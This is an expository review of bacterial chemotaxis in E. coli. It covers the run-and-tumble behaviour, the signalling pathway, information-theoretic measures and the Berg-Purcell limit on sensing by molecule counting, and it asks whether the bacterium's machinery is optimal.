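# How closely bacterial chemotaxis matches optimal inference and decision theory

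## How E. coli swims towards food, and what an optimality claim consists of

Chemotaxis is the movement of an organism towards or away from a chemical. Biologists understand it best in Escherichia coli, a bacterium that lives in soil and in the guts of humans and other animals. It swims towards amino acids and sugars and away from various toxins. A small number of proteins carry out the whole process, and biochemists have studied most of them individually. E. coli is therefore one of the few organisms for which physicists can calculate the best possible performance at a task and compare the organism's actual performance with it.

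Researchers disagree about how close the bacterium comes to that standard. Berg and Purcell concluded in *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977) that the design of the machinery was "nearly optimum", and most of the field came to accept this. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found instead that the cell's signalling carries about a hundredth of the information available at its surface. They reported this in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), a preprint later published in Nature Physics in January 2026. Endres's commentary on the new measurements, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), points out that cells may not need the information they lose, and that some researchers think cells swim to explore over long distances as well as to reach food. Whether a bacterium counts as optimal depends on what we assume it is optimising, so this section explains the parts of an optimality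 claim along with the biology.

### Runs and tumbles

An E. coli cell is about a micrometre across and swims with about six long helical filaments, called flagella, each driven by a rotary motor in the cell wall. During a run, the motors turn counterclockwise and the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path at about 20 micrometres a second (Berg, 1988, *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*). When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work independently and the cell tumbles, jerking about with little net movement. It then sets off in a new direction that is roughly random but somewhat biased towards the old one.

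Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. Both durations follow an exponential distribution, so a run that has already lasted three seconds is no more likely to end in the next instant than one that has just begun. Berg and Brown obtained figures like these in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed single cells. The BioNumbers database entry *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium* records their original terms, "runs" and "twiddles".

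At this scale viscosity far outweighs inertia. Berg and Purcell calculated that a cell swimming at top speed would coast less than a billionth of a centimetre, a fraction of the width of an atom, if its flagella suddenly stopped. The cell also cannot hold a straight course, because water molecules strike it at random and keep turning it (Brownian rotation). Berg puts the deviation at up to 90 degrees within 10 seconds, while Berg and Purcell give a characteristic time of a few seconds. Whatever the cell has learnt about its heading therefore soon goes out of date. Mattingly and colleagues tracked swimming cells and found that, with both tumbles and Brownian rotation, a typical cell's velocity along any fixed axis stays correlated with itself for about 1.2 seconds.

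In a uniform solution, the cell's path is a random walk. A gradient of an attractant, a chemical whose rising concentration makes the cell tumble less, biases the walk. Runs up the gradient last longer than usual, while runs down it keep roughly their ordinary length. Berg called E. coli an "optimist" for this reason. The bias is modest. In Berg's simulation of 100 cells over ten minutes each, the average velocity up the gradient, or climbing speed, was 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8 per cent of the swimming speed.

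The cell detects the gradient by sensing change over time. Brown and Berg showed this in 1974 by using an enzyme to generate attractant everywhere in a solution at once. The concentration rose without forming a spatial gradient, and runs in all directions grew longer. Comparing front with back would work badly for a swimming bacterium, because a moving cell always meets more molecules at its front. Berg observes that with a purely spatial mechanism, every new direction would look favourable.

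Two quantities describe what the cell encounters. Gradient steepness, g, is the fractional change of concentration per unit distance, here in units of 1/mm. The signal, s, is the rate of change in time of the logarithm of concentration c, as the swimming cell meets it:

s = d(log c)/dt = g·vₓ,

where vₓ is the part of the cell's velocity that points up the gradient. The second equality holds when the gradient itself does not change in time, and it means that the cell's own motion generates the entire signal. Take a gradient with g = 0.1 per millimetre, which stretches over about a centimetre. A cell that heads straight up it at 20 micrometres a second meets a signal of 0.002 per second, so during a typical run the concentration rises by one part in five hundred.

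### From receptor to motor

*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space* (Jiang, Ouyang and Tu, 2010) describes the short chain of proteins that connects the attractant with the motors. Receptors span the cell membrane. One type, Tar, binds aspartate; another, Tsr, binds serine; others detect sugars and short peptides. Inside the cell, an adaptor protein, CheW, and an enzyme, CheA, attach to the receptors. CheA is a kinase, so it transfers phosphate groups, first to itself and then to other proteins. When attractant binds to a receptor, the attached CheA becomes less active.

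Active CheA transfers its phosphate to CheY, a small messenger protein. Phosphorylated CheY diffuses through the cell to the motors, where it binds to the protein FliM and makes clockwise rotation more likely. A phosphatase, CheZ, continually removes the phosphate, so the level of phosphorylated CheY follows the current activity of CheA instead of building up. More attractant lowers CheA activity, which reduces phosphorylated CheY and leads to fewer tumbles and longer runs.

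The motors respond very steeply to CheY. *Bacterial chemotaxis* (Micali and Endres, 2015) cites a Hill coefficient of up to 20, a standard measure of steepness that equals 1 for simple binding. A motor is therefore sensitive only within a narrow band of CheY levels, and outside that band it almost always turns one way. Motors partly compensate by exchanging FliM molecules with the cell's interior, which shifts the band towards the cell's own CheY level.

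Two more enzymes, CheR and CheB, carry out adaptation. Each receptor has four main sites for methyl groups, which CheR adds and CheB removes. Each added methyl group raises kinase activity, so methylation can offset the effect of bound attractant. After a sudden rise in attractant, kinase activity drops within a fraction of a second, then returns to its resting level over roughly ten seconds.

The return is accurate because of which receptors the enzymes choose. CheR methylates inactive receptors and CheB demethylates active ones. Mello, Beserra and Tu (2020), in *Sequential modification of bacterial chemoreceptors is key for achieving both accurate adaptation*, write the average methylation level m as changing at the rate

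dm/dt = k₊(1 − a) − k₋a,

where a is kinase activity on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₊ and k₋ are rate constants proportional to the amounts of CheR and CheB. Methylation stops changing when a = k₊/(k₊ + k₋). The attractant concentration does not appear in that expression, so the resting activity is the same in a dilute solution as in a concentrated one. Mello and colleagues found that this depends on the order in which the enzymes fill the four sites. If they work through the sites in a fixed sequence, adaptation is close to perfect until a receptor runs out of free sites; if they pick sites at random, the resting activity shifts with concentration.

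### The standard receptor model

Most quantitative work on the pathway uses one formula for the response of the kinase to attractant. It treats a group of neighbouring receptors as a switch that is either wholly active or wholly inactive:

a = 1/(1 + exp(f)), with f = N[log c − μ(m)].

In this equation, a is the probability that the group is active, and f is the free-energy difference between its active and inactive states, in units of thermal energy. The two states are equally likely when f = 0, and a positive f makes the inactive state more likely. f depends on the natural logarithm of the concentration c and on the methylation term μ(m), which grows with m and includes the constants that set the units of concentration. N is the number of receptor pairs (dimers) that switch together. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* puts N at 10 to 20.

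N amplifies the response to a change in concentration. Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in log c changes a by −N·a(1 − a) times that amount. With activity at one half and N = 12, a 1 per cent rise in concentration lowers activity by 0.03, compared with 0.0025 for a receptor pair that switched alone. The gain is how much kinase activity changes for a given change in concentration. Mattingly and colleagues measured responses to aspartate and fitted a maximum gain of 3.5 per unit of log c, which at half activity corresponds to N = 14, well within the range.

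The formula also shows what adaptation does. When activity returns to its resting level, f does too, so μ(m) must have changed by the same amount as log c. The methylation level therefore stores the logarithm of the concentration the cell has recently encountered, and kinase activity reflects how far the current value differs from it.

The simple logarithm, log c, approximates the full expression log[(1 + c/K_I)/(1 + c/K_A)], where K_I and K_A are the dissociation constants of inactive and active receptors, the concentrations at which attractant occupies half of them. The approximation holds only when c is well above K_I and well below K_A. For methylaspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that experimenters often use, *Noise characteristics of the Escherichia coli rotary motor* uses constants of 0.02 and 0.5 millimolar, while the values of Jiang and colleagues are more than a hundredfold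 apart.

It is less clear whether receptors switch in the fixed-size blocks that the standard formula assumes. In *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*, Keegstra, Avgidis and colleagues (2026) studied mutants that lacked the adaptation enzymes and had only one receptor type. In 204 of 1,414 cells with the Tar receptor, kinase activity flipped between fully on and fully off with no attractant present, which implies that an array of thousands of proteins can act together. Their data fit a lattice model in which each unit influences only its neighbours, with a coupling strength within 3 per cent of the value at which the whole array would lock together. The standard formula is the limiting case of infinitely strong coupling. It still summarises the average response to attractant well but poorly predicts how much the array fluctuates on its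 own.

Experimenters measure the activity of the kinase CheA in living cells by Förster resonance energy transfer (FRET). They attach a yellow fluorescent label to CheZ and a red one to CheY. CheZ binds phosphorylated CheY, so the energy passing from the yellow label to the red one shows how active CheA is. But the cells are stuck to glass, so swimming has to be recorded separately, and CheY binding to CheZ is slower than the kinase itself, which blurs the fastest fluctuations.

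### Bits, rates and a rule about losses

Information theory offers a common unit for all the stages of this chain. One bit is what a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question supplies when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose a cell is as likely to be heading up a gradient as down it. A perfect reading of the direction supplies one bit; a reading that is right six times in ten supplies about 0.03 bits. In general, the information that an observed quantity Y gives about a hidden quantity X is

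I(X;Y) = S(X) − S(X|Y),

where S(X), the entropy, measures the uncertainty about X in advance and S(X|Y) the uncertainty that remains after one has observed Y. Micali and Endres favour this measure for cell signalling because it does not depend on units and picks up nonlinear relations that an ordinary correlation misses.

A single reading is a poor picture of a swimming bacterium, though. The signal changes with every turn and the cell may tumble at any moment, so one needs an information rate: the bits per second that one quantity newly reveals about the signal. For kinase activity Mattingly and colleagues define it as

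İ = lim (1/dt) · I(a(t+dt); s(t) | {a}), as dt goes to zero,

where {a} stands for the whole past record of activity. The expression asks how much the next instant of kinase activity adds to what that record already revealed about the present signal. A simpler measure of association between signal and swimming would mislead, because swimming produces the signal. As Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, point out, even a cell that did not respond to attractant at all would show such an association.

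The rates are small. In the 2021 experiments, kinase activity gained on the order of 0.01 bits of information per second in shallow gradients. If a cell used that information to guess once per second whether it was swimming up or down the gradient, it would be right about 56% of the time.

The motors cannot contain more information about the signal than kinase activity does, and kinase activity cannot contain more than the arrivals of attractant molecules. This follows from the data-processing rule, because kinase activity depends on the signal only through those arrivals, and the motors depend on it only through the kinase. Later stages can amplify, average or filter what reaches them, but they cannot restore information that an earlier stage has lost. Several motors that respond to the same CheY may jointly carry more information than any one of them, but never more than CheY does. The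 rule assumes that each stage affects only the stages after it, whereas a bacterium's tumbles alter the signal it meets next. Mattingly and colleagues therefore work in shallow gradients, where this feedback is negligible. There the sensing ratio, which is the information rate in kinase activity divided by the rate in molecule arrivals, must lie between 0 and 1.

### Estimating and acting

Anything that acts on noisy evidence has to estimate a hidden quantity and choose an action, and it can do one well and the other badly. For example, a cell that estimated s perfectly but tumbled whenever s was positive would swim away from its food. The estimation problem is to infer the current value of s from a noisy record of kinase activity. Statistics provides a best answer if we know how the signal and the noise usually behave. The decision problem is whether to tumble or keep running. The best choice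 depends not only on s but also on what the outcomes are worth and what each action can achieve. A tumble gives the cell a new direction, but the cell can't control which one.

A cell also does not have to hold an estimate of the signal anywhere. The course of kinase activity over time encodes the signal, and the later stages decode it. Mattingly and colleagues stress that the activity at a given moment is not the cell's estimate.

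The number of bits therefore does not by itself determine how useful a sensor is. Suppose one sensor reports how fast the concentration is changing, in four equally likely grades, but not whether it is rising or falling, and a second sensor reports only whether it is rising. The first delivers two bits and the second delivers one, yet the second is clearly more useful for choosing between running and tumbling. Micali and Endres write that, for a given distribution of inputs, one input-output relationship allows better inference than another exactly when it has higher mutual information, which is too strong as a general rule. The problem does not arise when comparing stages along a single chain, because each later stage holds a degraded copy of what the earlier stage held, so an ideal user of the earlier stage could do at least as well at any task.

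### The four parts of an optimality model

To call a bacterium optimal is to compare it with the solution of a mathematical problem. Researchers define that problem by choosing a set of available strategies, an objective (the quantity that the model assumes is being maximised), the constraints, and an environment. Changing any of these choices can change the solution.

An optimality claim depends on the set of strategies compared, which is easy to overlook. The 2021 model by Mattingly and colleagues allowed any rule for how the chance of ending a run depends on past signals, but fixed the swimming speed, average tumble rate and typical tumble angle at measured values. The optimum is therefore the best that a cell can do if it runs and tumbles as E. coli does, and the comparison excludes bacteria that could steer.

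They chose climbing speed in a steady gradient as the objective, which is natural and convenient to measure. Endres recalls that Celani and Vergassola proposed a more cautious objective in 2010, in which a cell maximizes the amount of attractant it is guaranteed to get, whatever the concentration profile. Endres also cites work on occasional very long runs, which slow down precise climbing but help a population spread between patches of food. A cell built for either purpose would look mediocre if judged by its climbing speed.

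How demanding the standard is depends on the constraints it includes. The physical limit is the best accuracy any sensor could achieve by registering arriving molecules. It leaves out the cell's other constraints, such as the noise of its own proteins, the energy it spends, and the need to serve several attractants with one receptor array. Tighter constraints may also change which kind of response is best. *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis* (Soyer and Goldstein, 2011) modelled cells that respond only to the absolute level of attractant. These cells achieved significant chemotaxis if their sensitivity was low and they spent much of their time tumbling, and under some conditions this response was optimal.

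In an optimality claim, the environment is the set of concentrations and gradients the cell encounters. In *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli*, Strong, Freedman and colleagues solved for the best strategy when the signal is strong relative to the noise and when it is weak. They concluded that the best strategy depends on the surroundings and on the individual bacterium.

*Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* considers how long E. coli should average its receptor readings. The strategies are different averaging times, the objective is to tell whether the concentration has changed during a run, the main constraint is noise from the binding of attractant, and the environment is a gradient about a centimetre long. Under these assumptions, the measured averaging time of around a tenth of a second is both sufficient and necessary,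 and the paper infers that the system evolved to sense shallow gradients optimally. The calculation supports the claim about averaging times, but the inference about evolution also requires that selection took place in shallow gradients. This is doubtful for laboratory strains, which researchers have long selected in assays where bacteria migrate together. Mattingly and colleagues note that the gradients in those assays reach 1 per millimetre or more, at least ten times as steep as the gradient assumed in the calculation.

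## The limit set by counting molecules

A cell can detect an attractant only through the molecules that reach its surface, and these arrive at random. Even in a uniform solution, the number that arrive varies from one second to the next. This noise sets the physical limit on sensing. Berg and Purcell calculated the limit for a sphere that counts the molecules inside it, a single receptor, and a cell with many receptors, each closer to a real bacterium than the last. They then argued from experiments on swimming bacteria that E. coli comes close to the limit.

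Here a is the radius of the cell (not kinase activity), D is the diffusion constant of the attractant, c is its concentration in molecules per unit volume, and T is the time spent measuring. For a small molecule in water, D is about 1,000 square micrometres per second.

### Counting the molecules in a sphere

An idealised device registers at every instant exactly how many molecules are inside a sphere of radius a, while the molecules diffuse freely in and out. The average count is m = (4/3)πa³c, where c is the concentration. Because the molecules move independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a single reading has a fractional error of 1/√m. At 1 micromolar, a cubic micrometre contains about 600 molecules and a sphere of radius 1 micrometre about 2,500, so one reading has an error of about 2 per cent.

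Averaging many readings reduces the error, but two readings in quick succession mostly count the same molecules. A fresh reading has to wait until diffusion has replaced them. Berg and Purcell worked out the typical time for this as τ = 2a²/(5D), which makes a measurement of length T worth T/(2τ) independent readings. The error is then

(Δc/c)² = (2τ/T)·(1/m) = 3/(5πTDca), or Δc/c = (5πTDca/3)^(−1/2).

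In the example, τ is 0.4 milliseconds, so one second is equivalent to 1,250 readings, which reduce the error from 2 per cent to 0.056 per cent. The error depends on the sphere's radius, not its volume, because a larger sphere holds more molecules but also takes longer to exchange them.

### From one receptor to a whole cell

A receptor provides a much cruder record, since it is either occupied or empty. Berg and Purcell treated its binding site as a circular patch of radius b, about 1 nanometre, where molecules land at a rate of 4Dbc. A bound molecule stays for an average time τ_b, and the site is occupied a fraction p of the time. The cell averages the occupancy over time T to estimate p, then infers c from it.

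The average occupancy fluctuates with variance 2p(1 − p)²τ_b/T, and a small fractional change in c shifts p by p(1 − p) times that change. Dividing the variance by the square of this sensitivity gives (Δc/c)² = 2τ_b/(pT). In a steady state, molecules leave the site as often as they bind to it, so p/τ_b = 4Dbc(1 − p). Substituting this gives

(Δc/c)² = 2/ν, with ν = 4Dbc(1 − p)T.

Here ν is the number of molecules that bind during the measurement and have not occupied the receptor before. Only these give information about the concentration further away, because a molecule that has just left the receptor is close enough to return whatever that concentration is. At 1 micromolar and half occupancy, a single receptor needs about 17 seconds to reach an error of 1 per cent, while the perfect counter needs about 3 milliseconds.

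When a cell has many receptors, a molecule released by one may bind to its neighbour, so the two receptors' records are correlated. Berg and Purcell accounted for this by extending the same reasoning to the whole cell, counting each molecule only the first time it occupies any receptor. The error is again √(2/ν), but now ν = J(1 − p)T, where J is the rate at which the receptors would collect molecules if they absorbed every one that touched them.

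A sphere that absorbs every molecule reaching it collects 4πDac molecules per second. By solving an equivalent problem in electrostatics, Berg and Purcell found that M well-separated patches collect

J = 4πDac · Mb/(Mb + πa).

This is half the maximum when M = πa/b, or about 3,100 receptors for a cell of radius 1 micrometre. These receptors cover less than a thousandth of the cell's surface.

So few receptors suffice because a diffusing molecule that has touched the cell is likely to touch it many more times before it wanders away. A molecule at distance r from the centre of a cell of radius a has a probability a/r of ever reaching the surface. At a height of one patch radius, b, above the surface, this probability is a/(a + b), or 99.9 per cent, and the molecule will return a/b = 1,000 times on average before it escapes. It has less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting a receptor on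 each return, but a good chance of hitting at least one over 1,000 returns. This rough reasoning gives almost the same formula as the exact calculation, with 4 in place of π.

The receptors have to be far apart. If the 3,100 patches merged into one patch of the same total area, it would collect 1/56 of the maximum instead of a half, because molecules returning to the surface would mostly miss it. Spacing dispersed receptors evenly rather than randomly changes the amount collected by only a few per cent. The cell also has room for hundreds of different receptor types, each collecting its own molecule almost as well as if it had the entire surface.

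In measurements of how the virus phage lambda attaches to E. coli, the attachment rate rose with the number of receptors on the bacterium and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. The rate reached half its maximum with fewer than 500 receptors, which covered about 0.5 per cent of the cell's surface. The absolute rate was four times higher than the formula allows. Berg and Purcell suggested that an error in counting the viruses or the bacteria could explain this.

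Putting J at half its maximum into the error formula gives their main result:

Δc/c = [πTDca(1 − p)]^(−1/2).

A bacterium cannot get around this limit by swimming faster. As it swims, it pushes aside the fluid ahead of it and carries along a nearly stationary layer, which molecules must still cross by diffusion. Swimming at 30 micrometres a second raises the intake of a small nutrient by about 2.5 per cent, and doubling the intake would take a speed of about 3 millimetres a second. Doubling it by stirring the surrounding fluid would take more than 10,000 times the power needed to push the cell through the water.

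For a cell of radius 1 micrometre with half-occupied receptors at 1 micromolar, the formula gives an error of about 0.1 per cent for a one-second measurement. In the gradient of 0.1 per millimetre described earlier, the concentration rises by 0.2 per cent during a one-second run straight up the gradient. To detect this rise, the cell needs two measurements. If it compares the first half-second with the second, the average concentrations differ by only 0.1 per cent, while the error in their difference is about 0.2 per cent. Even this idealised cell would therefore judge its direction correctly only about seven times in ten.

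### The argument that E. coli is nearly optimal

Berg and Purcell turned the error formula into a minimum time. Suppose a cell makes two successive measurements, each lasting T. While the signal is s, the concentration changes between them by a fraction sT. They required this change to exceed the standard deviation of the difference, which is √2 times the error of one measurement. For a cell that captures half the maximum, this means

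T³ > 2/[πDca(1 − p)s²],

and the whole comparison takes 2T.

A cell has about the length of one run to compare concentrations, because what it measured before a tumble is of little use afterwards. Berg and Purcell calculated the minimum time needed for this comparison in three sets of experiments where bacteria had visibly responded to attractant.

In Brown and Berg's experiments with enzymes, a steady rise in glutamate doubled the mean run length from 0.67 to 1.34 seconds. Dahlquist's group used a serine gradient with a decay length of about 1.4 centimetres and also found that runs could double in length. In the capillary assay, experimenters dip a thin tube of attractant into a suspension of bacteria and count those that swim in. For this assay, Berg and Purcell used the lowest concentrations that had produced a response. The last column of the table applies their formula to a hypothetical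 cell that uses only one capture in 100.

| Experiment | Attractant | Minimum comparison time | Minimum if 1 capture in 100 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration rising in time | Glutamate | 0.087 s | 0.4 s |
| Defined spatial gradient | Serine | 0.27 s | 1.3 s |
| Capillary threshold | Methylaspartate | 0.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Capillary threshold | Galactose | 1.4 s | 6.5 s |

Berg and Purcell inferred from the minimum times that the bacteria compare concentrations within about a second. If the comparison took much longer, cells could not bias their random walks effectively, and even 5 seconds would be too long. Berg and Purcell concluded that the machinery was nearly optimal.

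The calculation gives the time an ideal cell would need for the task, and the experiments show that real cells respond. Together they establish that the task is physically possible in the time available, but not how accurately E. coli performs it, because nobody had measured the cell's own error.

The table also shows that the test is weak. The minimum time depends on the cube root of the number of captures used, so a cell that wasted 99 per cent of them would need only 4.6 times as long. It would still pass easily in the glutamate experiment, and in the serine experiment the time it needed would be roughly the length of a run. Only the capillary thresholds would rule out such a cell, and Berg and Purcell called those experiments difficult to analyse because the response is complex and the gradient at the mouth of the tube is hard to define.

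Even there, a population can respond without every cell making a reliable comparison during each run. A mean run length or a count of cells in a tube averages over many decisions, and a small bias in each can add up to a clear effect. Requiring the change to exceed one standard deviation is a convention, and a biased random walk can make progress with a smaller change.

The agreement between the minimum time and the run length also depends on the gradient chosen. Mugler repeats the argument in *Physical limits to chemical sensing by cells and cell populations*, using a concentration of 1 millimolar and g = 0.01 per millimetre. He gets a minimum of about 0.5 seconds, against runs of about 1 second, and he too concludes that the design is nearly optimal. In a gradient ten times as steep, the same formula gives about 0.1 seconds. The comparison is therefore informative only if the gradient is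 the shallowest that the cell can follow, and even then it cannot distinguish a very good sensor from a mediocre one that averages its errors over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues later measured the signalling of single cells and found the hundredfold shortfall, which the older argument could not have ruled out.

### Two predictions about the receptors

Berg and Purcell inferred from near-optimality that receptors should be spread widely over the cell surface instead of crowding around the flagella. They also inferred that almost every molecule a receptor catches should affect the signal that controls the motors. These were predictions, since nobody yet knew where the receptors were or how much of their signal reached the motors.

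The prediction about position was wrong. Microscopists later found that E. coli gathers most of its receptors in large, dense arrays, usually at one or both ends of the cell. Berg and Purcell were right that the receptors do not crowd around the flagella, but the arrangement is close to the single large patch that they had calculated would collect molecules poorly.

As a rough estimate from their formulas, an absorbing disc of radius 0.25 micrometres on a cell of radius 1 micrometre collects about 8 per cent of the maximum, compared with 50 per cent for 3,100 dispersed receptors. The disc's counting error is therefore about 2.5 times that of the dispersed receptors. Adding receptors to the disc hardly helps. Endres and Wingreen (2009), in *Maximum Likelihood and the Single Receptor*, point out that the number needed to catch everything reaching a patch is about the patch's radius divided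 by the receptor's, which here is 250. An array of thousands has far more than it needs for capture, and its receptors compete for the same molecules.

Clustering lets receptors amplify one another's responses, which could help the cell more than the lost molecules hurt it. But Bialek and Setayeshgar show in *Cooperativity, sensitivity and noise in biochemical signaling* that cooperation between receptors makes the physical limit easier to approach without reducing the noise from random arrivals. The clustered cell therefore has a worse limit than it would if its receptors were spread out, which counts against the claim that the need to count molecules shaped its design.

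The prediction that nearly every capture counts did no better, given the small share of the available information that reaches the kinase.

### Comparing over time or across the cell

A cell could in principle find the gradient without swimming through it, by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. Counting noise alone does not rule this out. For the serine gradient, Berg and Purcell calculated that each half of the cell would have to measure for at least 1.7 seconds. This minimum might be shorter for a bacterium, which is about twice as long as it is wide.

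The real obstacle is the cell's own motion. A sphere moving at speed v through a uniform solution receives about 1 + 3av/D times as many molecules at the front as at the back. A stationary sphere in a true gradient of decay length L receives about 1 + a/L times as many on the high side as on the low side. Swimming therefore creates a false gradient with a decay length of D/(3v). At 15 micrometres a second, this length is about 0.002 centimetres, which makes the false gradient about 600 times as steep as the real one in the serine experiment.

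A cell might learn to subtract the false gradient if it were constant. But the false gradient is 600 times the real one, so a variation in swimming speed of less than 0.2 per cent would change it by as much as the real gradient contributes. The problem remains severe even though, as Berg and Purcell noted, bacteria absorb only a few per cent of the molecules that reach them, so receptors at the back can still detect many that have already touched the front.

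Comparison over time largely avoids this problem. Mora and Wingreen (2010) explain in *Limits of sensing temporal concentration changes by single cells* that diffusion replaces the molecules around the cell much faster than the cell travels its own length. The characteristic speed of diffusion, D/a, where D is the diffusion coefficient and a is the cell's size, is about 1,000 micrometres a second, while the cell swims at about 30. As the bacterium moves, the concentration therefore appears to change over time almost uniformly across its whole surface.

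The balance between spatial and temporal comparison is different for large, slow cells. Berg and Purcell considered the slime mould Dictyostelium, which has a radius of about 5 micrometres and crawls at 0.2 micrometres a second. In the shallowest gradient known to attract it, the cell would need at least 16 seconds to compare concentrations across its body and about 17 seconds to compare them over time, so they could not decide between the two methods.

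The argument against spatial sensing therefore applies to fast swimmers, not to all bacteria. Some bacteria also crawl slowly over surfaces by extending and retracting thin filaments called pili, which is known as twitching. In *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, Wheeler, Foster and Durham (2024) studied twitching Pseudomonas aeruginosa and found that changes in concentration over time did not alter the cells' movement. They also tracked fluorescent proteins inside stationary cells while a gradient changed direction, and concluded that individual cells sense the gradient in space. This result contradicts the common belief that bacteria are too small for spatial sensing, but it fits Berg and Purcell's physics because a stationary cell produces no false gradient.

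The same species, P. aeruginosa, relies mainly on changes over time when it swims, as the review *The type IV pilus steering committee* describes. Cells fixed to a surface by their flagella also respond to such changes by altering how their motors rotate. The better method seems to depend on how the cell moves.

### Corrections to the limit

Physicists have since revised each of the formulas for concentration sensing. Most revisions change the error by a factor of two or less, and none changes its basic dependence on T, D, c and the size of the sensor. But they show that the 1977 result was not strictly a limit.

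A sphere that absorbs every molecule on contact is a better sensor than the perfect counter. Aquino, Wingreen and Endres (2015) compare the two in *Know the Single-Receptor Sensing Limit?* The absorber counts 4πDacT molecules, each once, so its squared error is 1/(4πDacT). The counter's squared error is 2.4 times as large because molecules diffuse in and out and it counts some of them repeatedly. In the example at 1 micromolar, the absorber's error after one second is 0.036 per cent, compared with 0.056 per cent for the counter.

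Berg and Purcell had asserted that the best way to use a single receptor's record was to average its occupancy. According to *Thermodynamics of statistical inference by cells* (2014), many researchers accepted the resulting formula as a fundamental limit for some 30 years. Endres and Wingreen showed that maximum likelihood, which chooses the concentration that makes the observed record most probable, gives a better estimate from the same record.

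Suppose the receptor binds and releases n molecules during the measurement, and is empty for a total time T_u and occupied for a total time T_b. If an empty receptor binds molecules at rate k₊c and an occupied one releases them at rate k₋, the probability of the record is proportional to

exp(−k₋T_b) · exp(−k₊cT_u) · k₋ⁿ · (k₊c)ⁿ.

The concentration c appears in the likelihood only alongside T_u and n. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the estimate c = n/(k₊T_u), where n is the number of bindings and T_u is the time during which binding was possible. The lengths of the occupied periods do not affect this estimate, because how long a molecule stays bound depends on the strength of its bond and not on the concentration. Averaging the occupancy includes these uninformative times and has a squared error of 2/n, compared with 1/n for maximum likelihood.

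It is unclear how a cell could respond only to the empty periods. Endres and Wingreen suggest that it might instead count binding events, with each receptor sending a fixed pulse of signal for every molecule that binds. This works almost as well if molecules leave quickly. Mora and Wingreen note that E. coli does not do this, because its receptors signal continuously while a molecule is bound. They also prove that a continuously signalling receptor cannot beat the factor of 2 in thermal equilibrium. To beat it, the receptor would have to spend energy to make the occupied periods more uniform in length.

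Even without maximum likelihood, a weighted average can slightly outperform a uniform one. *Fundamental Limits to Cellular Sensing* (ten Wolde, Becker and colleagues, 2015) describes signalling networks that give extra weight to the beginning and end of the record, which are less correlated with each other than neighbouring moments are. Such a network can outperform the uniform average by 12 per cent when the measurement lasts about as long as the receptor's correlation time.

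A separate dispute concerned what happens between a molecule's arrival at the receptor and its binding. Berg and Purcell had absorbed these details into the effective size of the patch. In 2005 Bialek and Setayeshgar, in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, treated the occupancy of the receptor as a system with thermal fluctuations and derived the noise from its average response to a disturbance. For a receptor of size b that binds molecules in contact with it at rate k, the result is

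(Δc/c)² = 1/(πDbcT) + 2/[kc(1 − p)T].

The first term comes from diffusion and remains however fast the receptor binds. The second comes from the randomness of binding. Their method also shows how the limit for a group of receptors depends on the group's size, and it applies inside the cell too. They used it to estimate how precisely a flagellar motor could read the level of phosphorylated CheY. The limit for a two-second reading was about 5 per cent, and the motor's switching behaviour implied a precision of about 10 per cent. That estimate assumed a Hill coefficient of 10. With the value of 20 from later work, the same formula makes the motor slightly more precise than the supposed limit allows, so such comparisons are reliable only to within a factor of about two.

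The diffusion term in the 2005 formula lacks the factor 1 − p that appears in Berg and Purcell's. This matters when receptors are nearly full. A receptor that is almost always occupied can register few new molecules, so its error should grow without bound, but the diffusion term stays the same. Kaizu, de Ronde and colleagues (2014), in *The Berg-Purcell limit revisited*, analysed the same model by a different method and obtained

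(Δc/c)² = 1/[2πDbc(1 − p)T] + 2/[kc(1 − p)T].

The new formula includes the missing factor, and its diffusion term has the form that Berg and Purcell gave it. Simulations of individual molecules agreed closely with this formula and not with the 2005 one. The derivation assumes that whenever a molecule leaves the receptor, the other molecules around the receptor are evenly distributed. This assumption fails only if a second molecule binds and leaves before the first has diffused away, which ten Wolde and colleagues show is rare at biological concentrations. A molecule that has just left may return several times, but these returns happen quickly, do not depend on the concentration, and only lengthen the time for which the receptor is effectively occupied.

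ten Wolde and colleagues attribute the missing factor to an approximation in the 2005 method, which ignores the correlation between the receptor's state and the concentration next to it. They add that the factor matters less for a cell with many receptors, because some are always free. Aquino and colleagues accept the 2014 formula as the correct one for averaging but dispute which of its terms corresponds to Berg and Purcell's limit, since the binding rate k itself depends on diffusion when binding is fast.

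This dispute makes little difference for E. coli, because the two diffusion terms are equal when p is one half and, according to Mora and Wingreen, adaptation keeps the receptors near that point, where they respond most strongly to a change.

### The limit for a changing concentration

All these formulas describe the measurement of a constant concentration, whereas a swimming bacterium needs to know how fast the concentration is changing. Mora and Wingreen derived the corresponding limit in 2010. They considered a concentration that rises or falls steadily and asked how accurately an absorbing sphere could estimate the rate from the arrival times of the molecules. The best method is to fit a straight line to the rate of arrivals, and maximum likelihood offers no further advantage. In terms of the signal s, the squared error is

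(Δs)² = 12/(4πDacT³) = 3/(πDacT³).

The variance falls as the cube of the measuring time T, so doubling T reduces it eightfold. One factor of T arises because a longer measurement collects more molecules. The other two arise because the concentration has longer to change, so the same error in concentration produces a smaller error in the rate. Berg and Purcell's minimum time involved a cube root because their analysis already had this dependence.

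For the one-second run at 1 micromolar considered above, the absorbing sphere measures the signal of 0.002 per second with an error of 0.0013 per second and would judge the direction correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The cell in Berg and Purcell's analysis managed about 70 per cent, with a variance about 11 times as large, so a bacterium that matched their 1977 formula exactly would still be well short of the physical limit. One factor of two in the variance comes from capturing only half the molecules, another from having half its receptors occupied, and a third from averaging occupancy instead of counting arrivals. The remaining factor of 4/3 comes from comparing two halves of the run instead of fitting a line to all of it.

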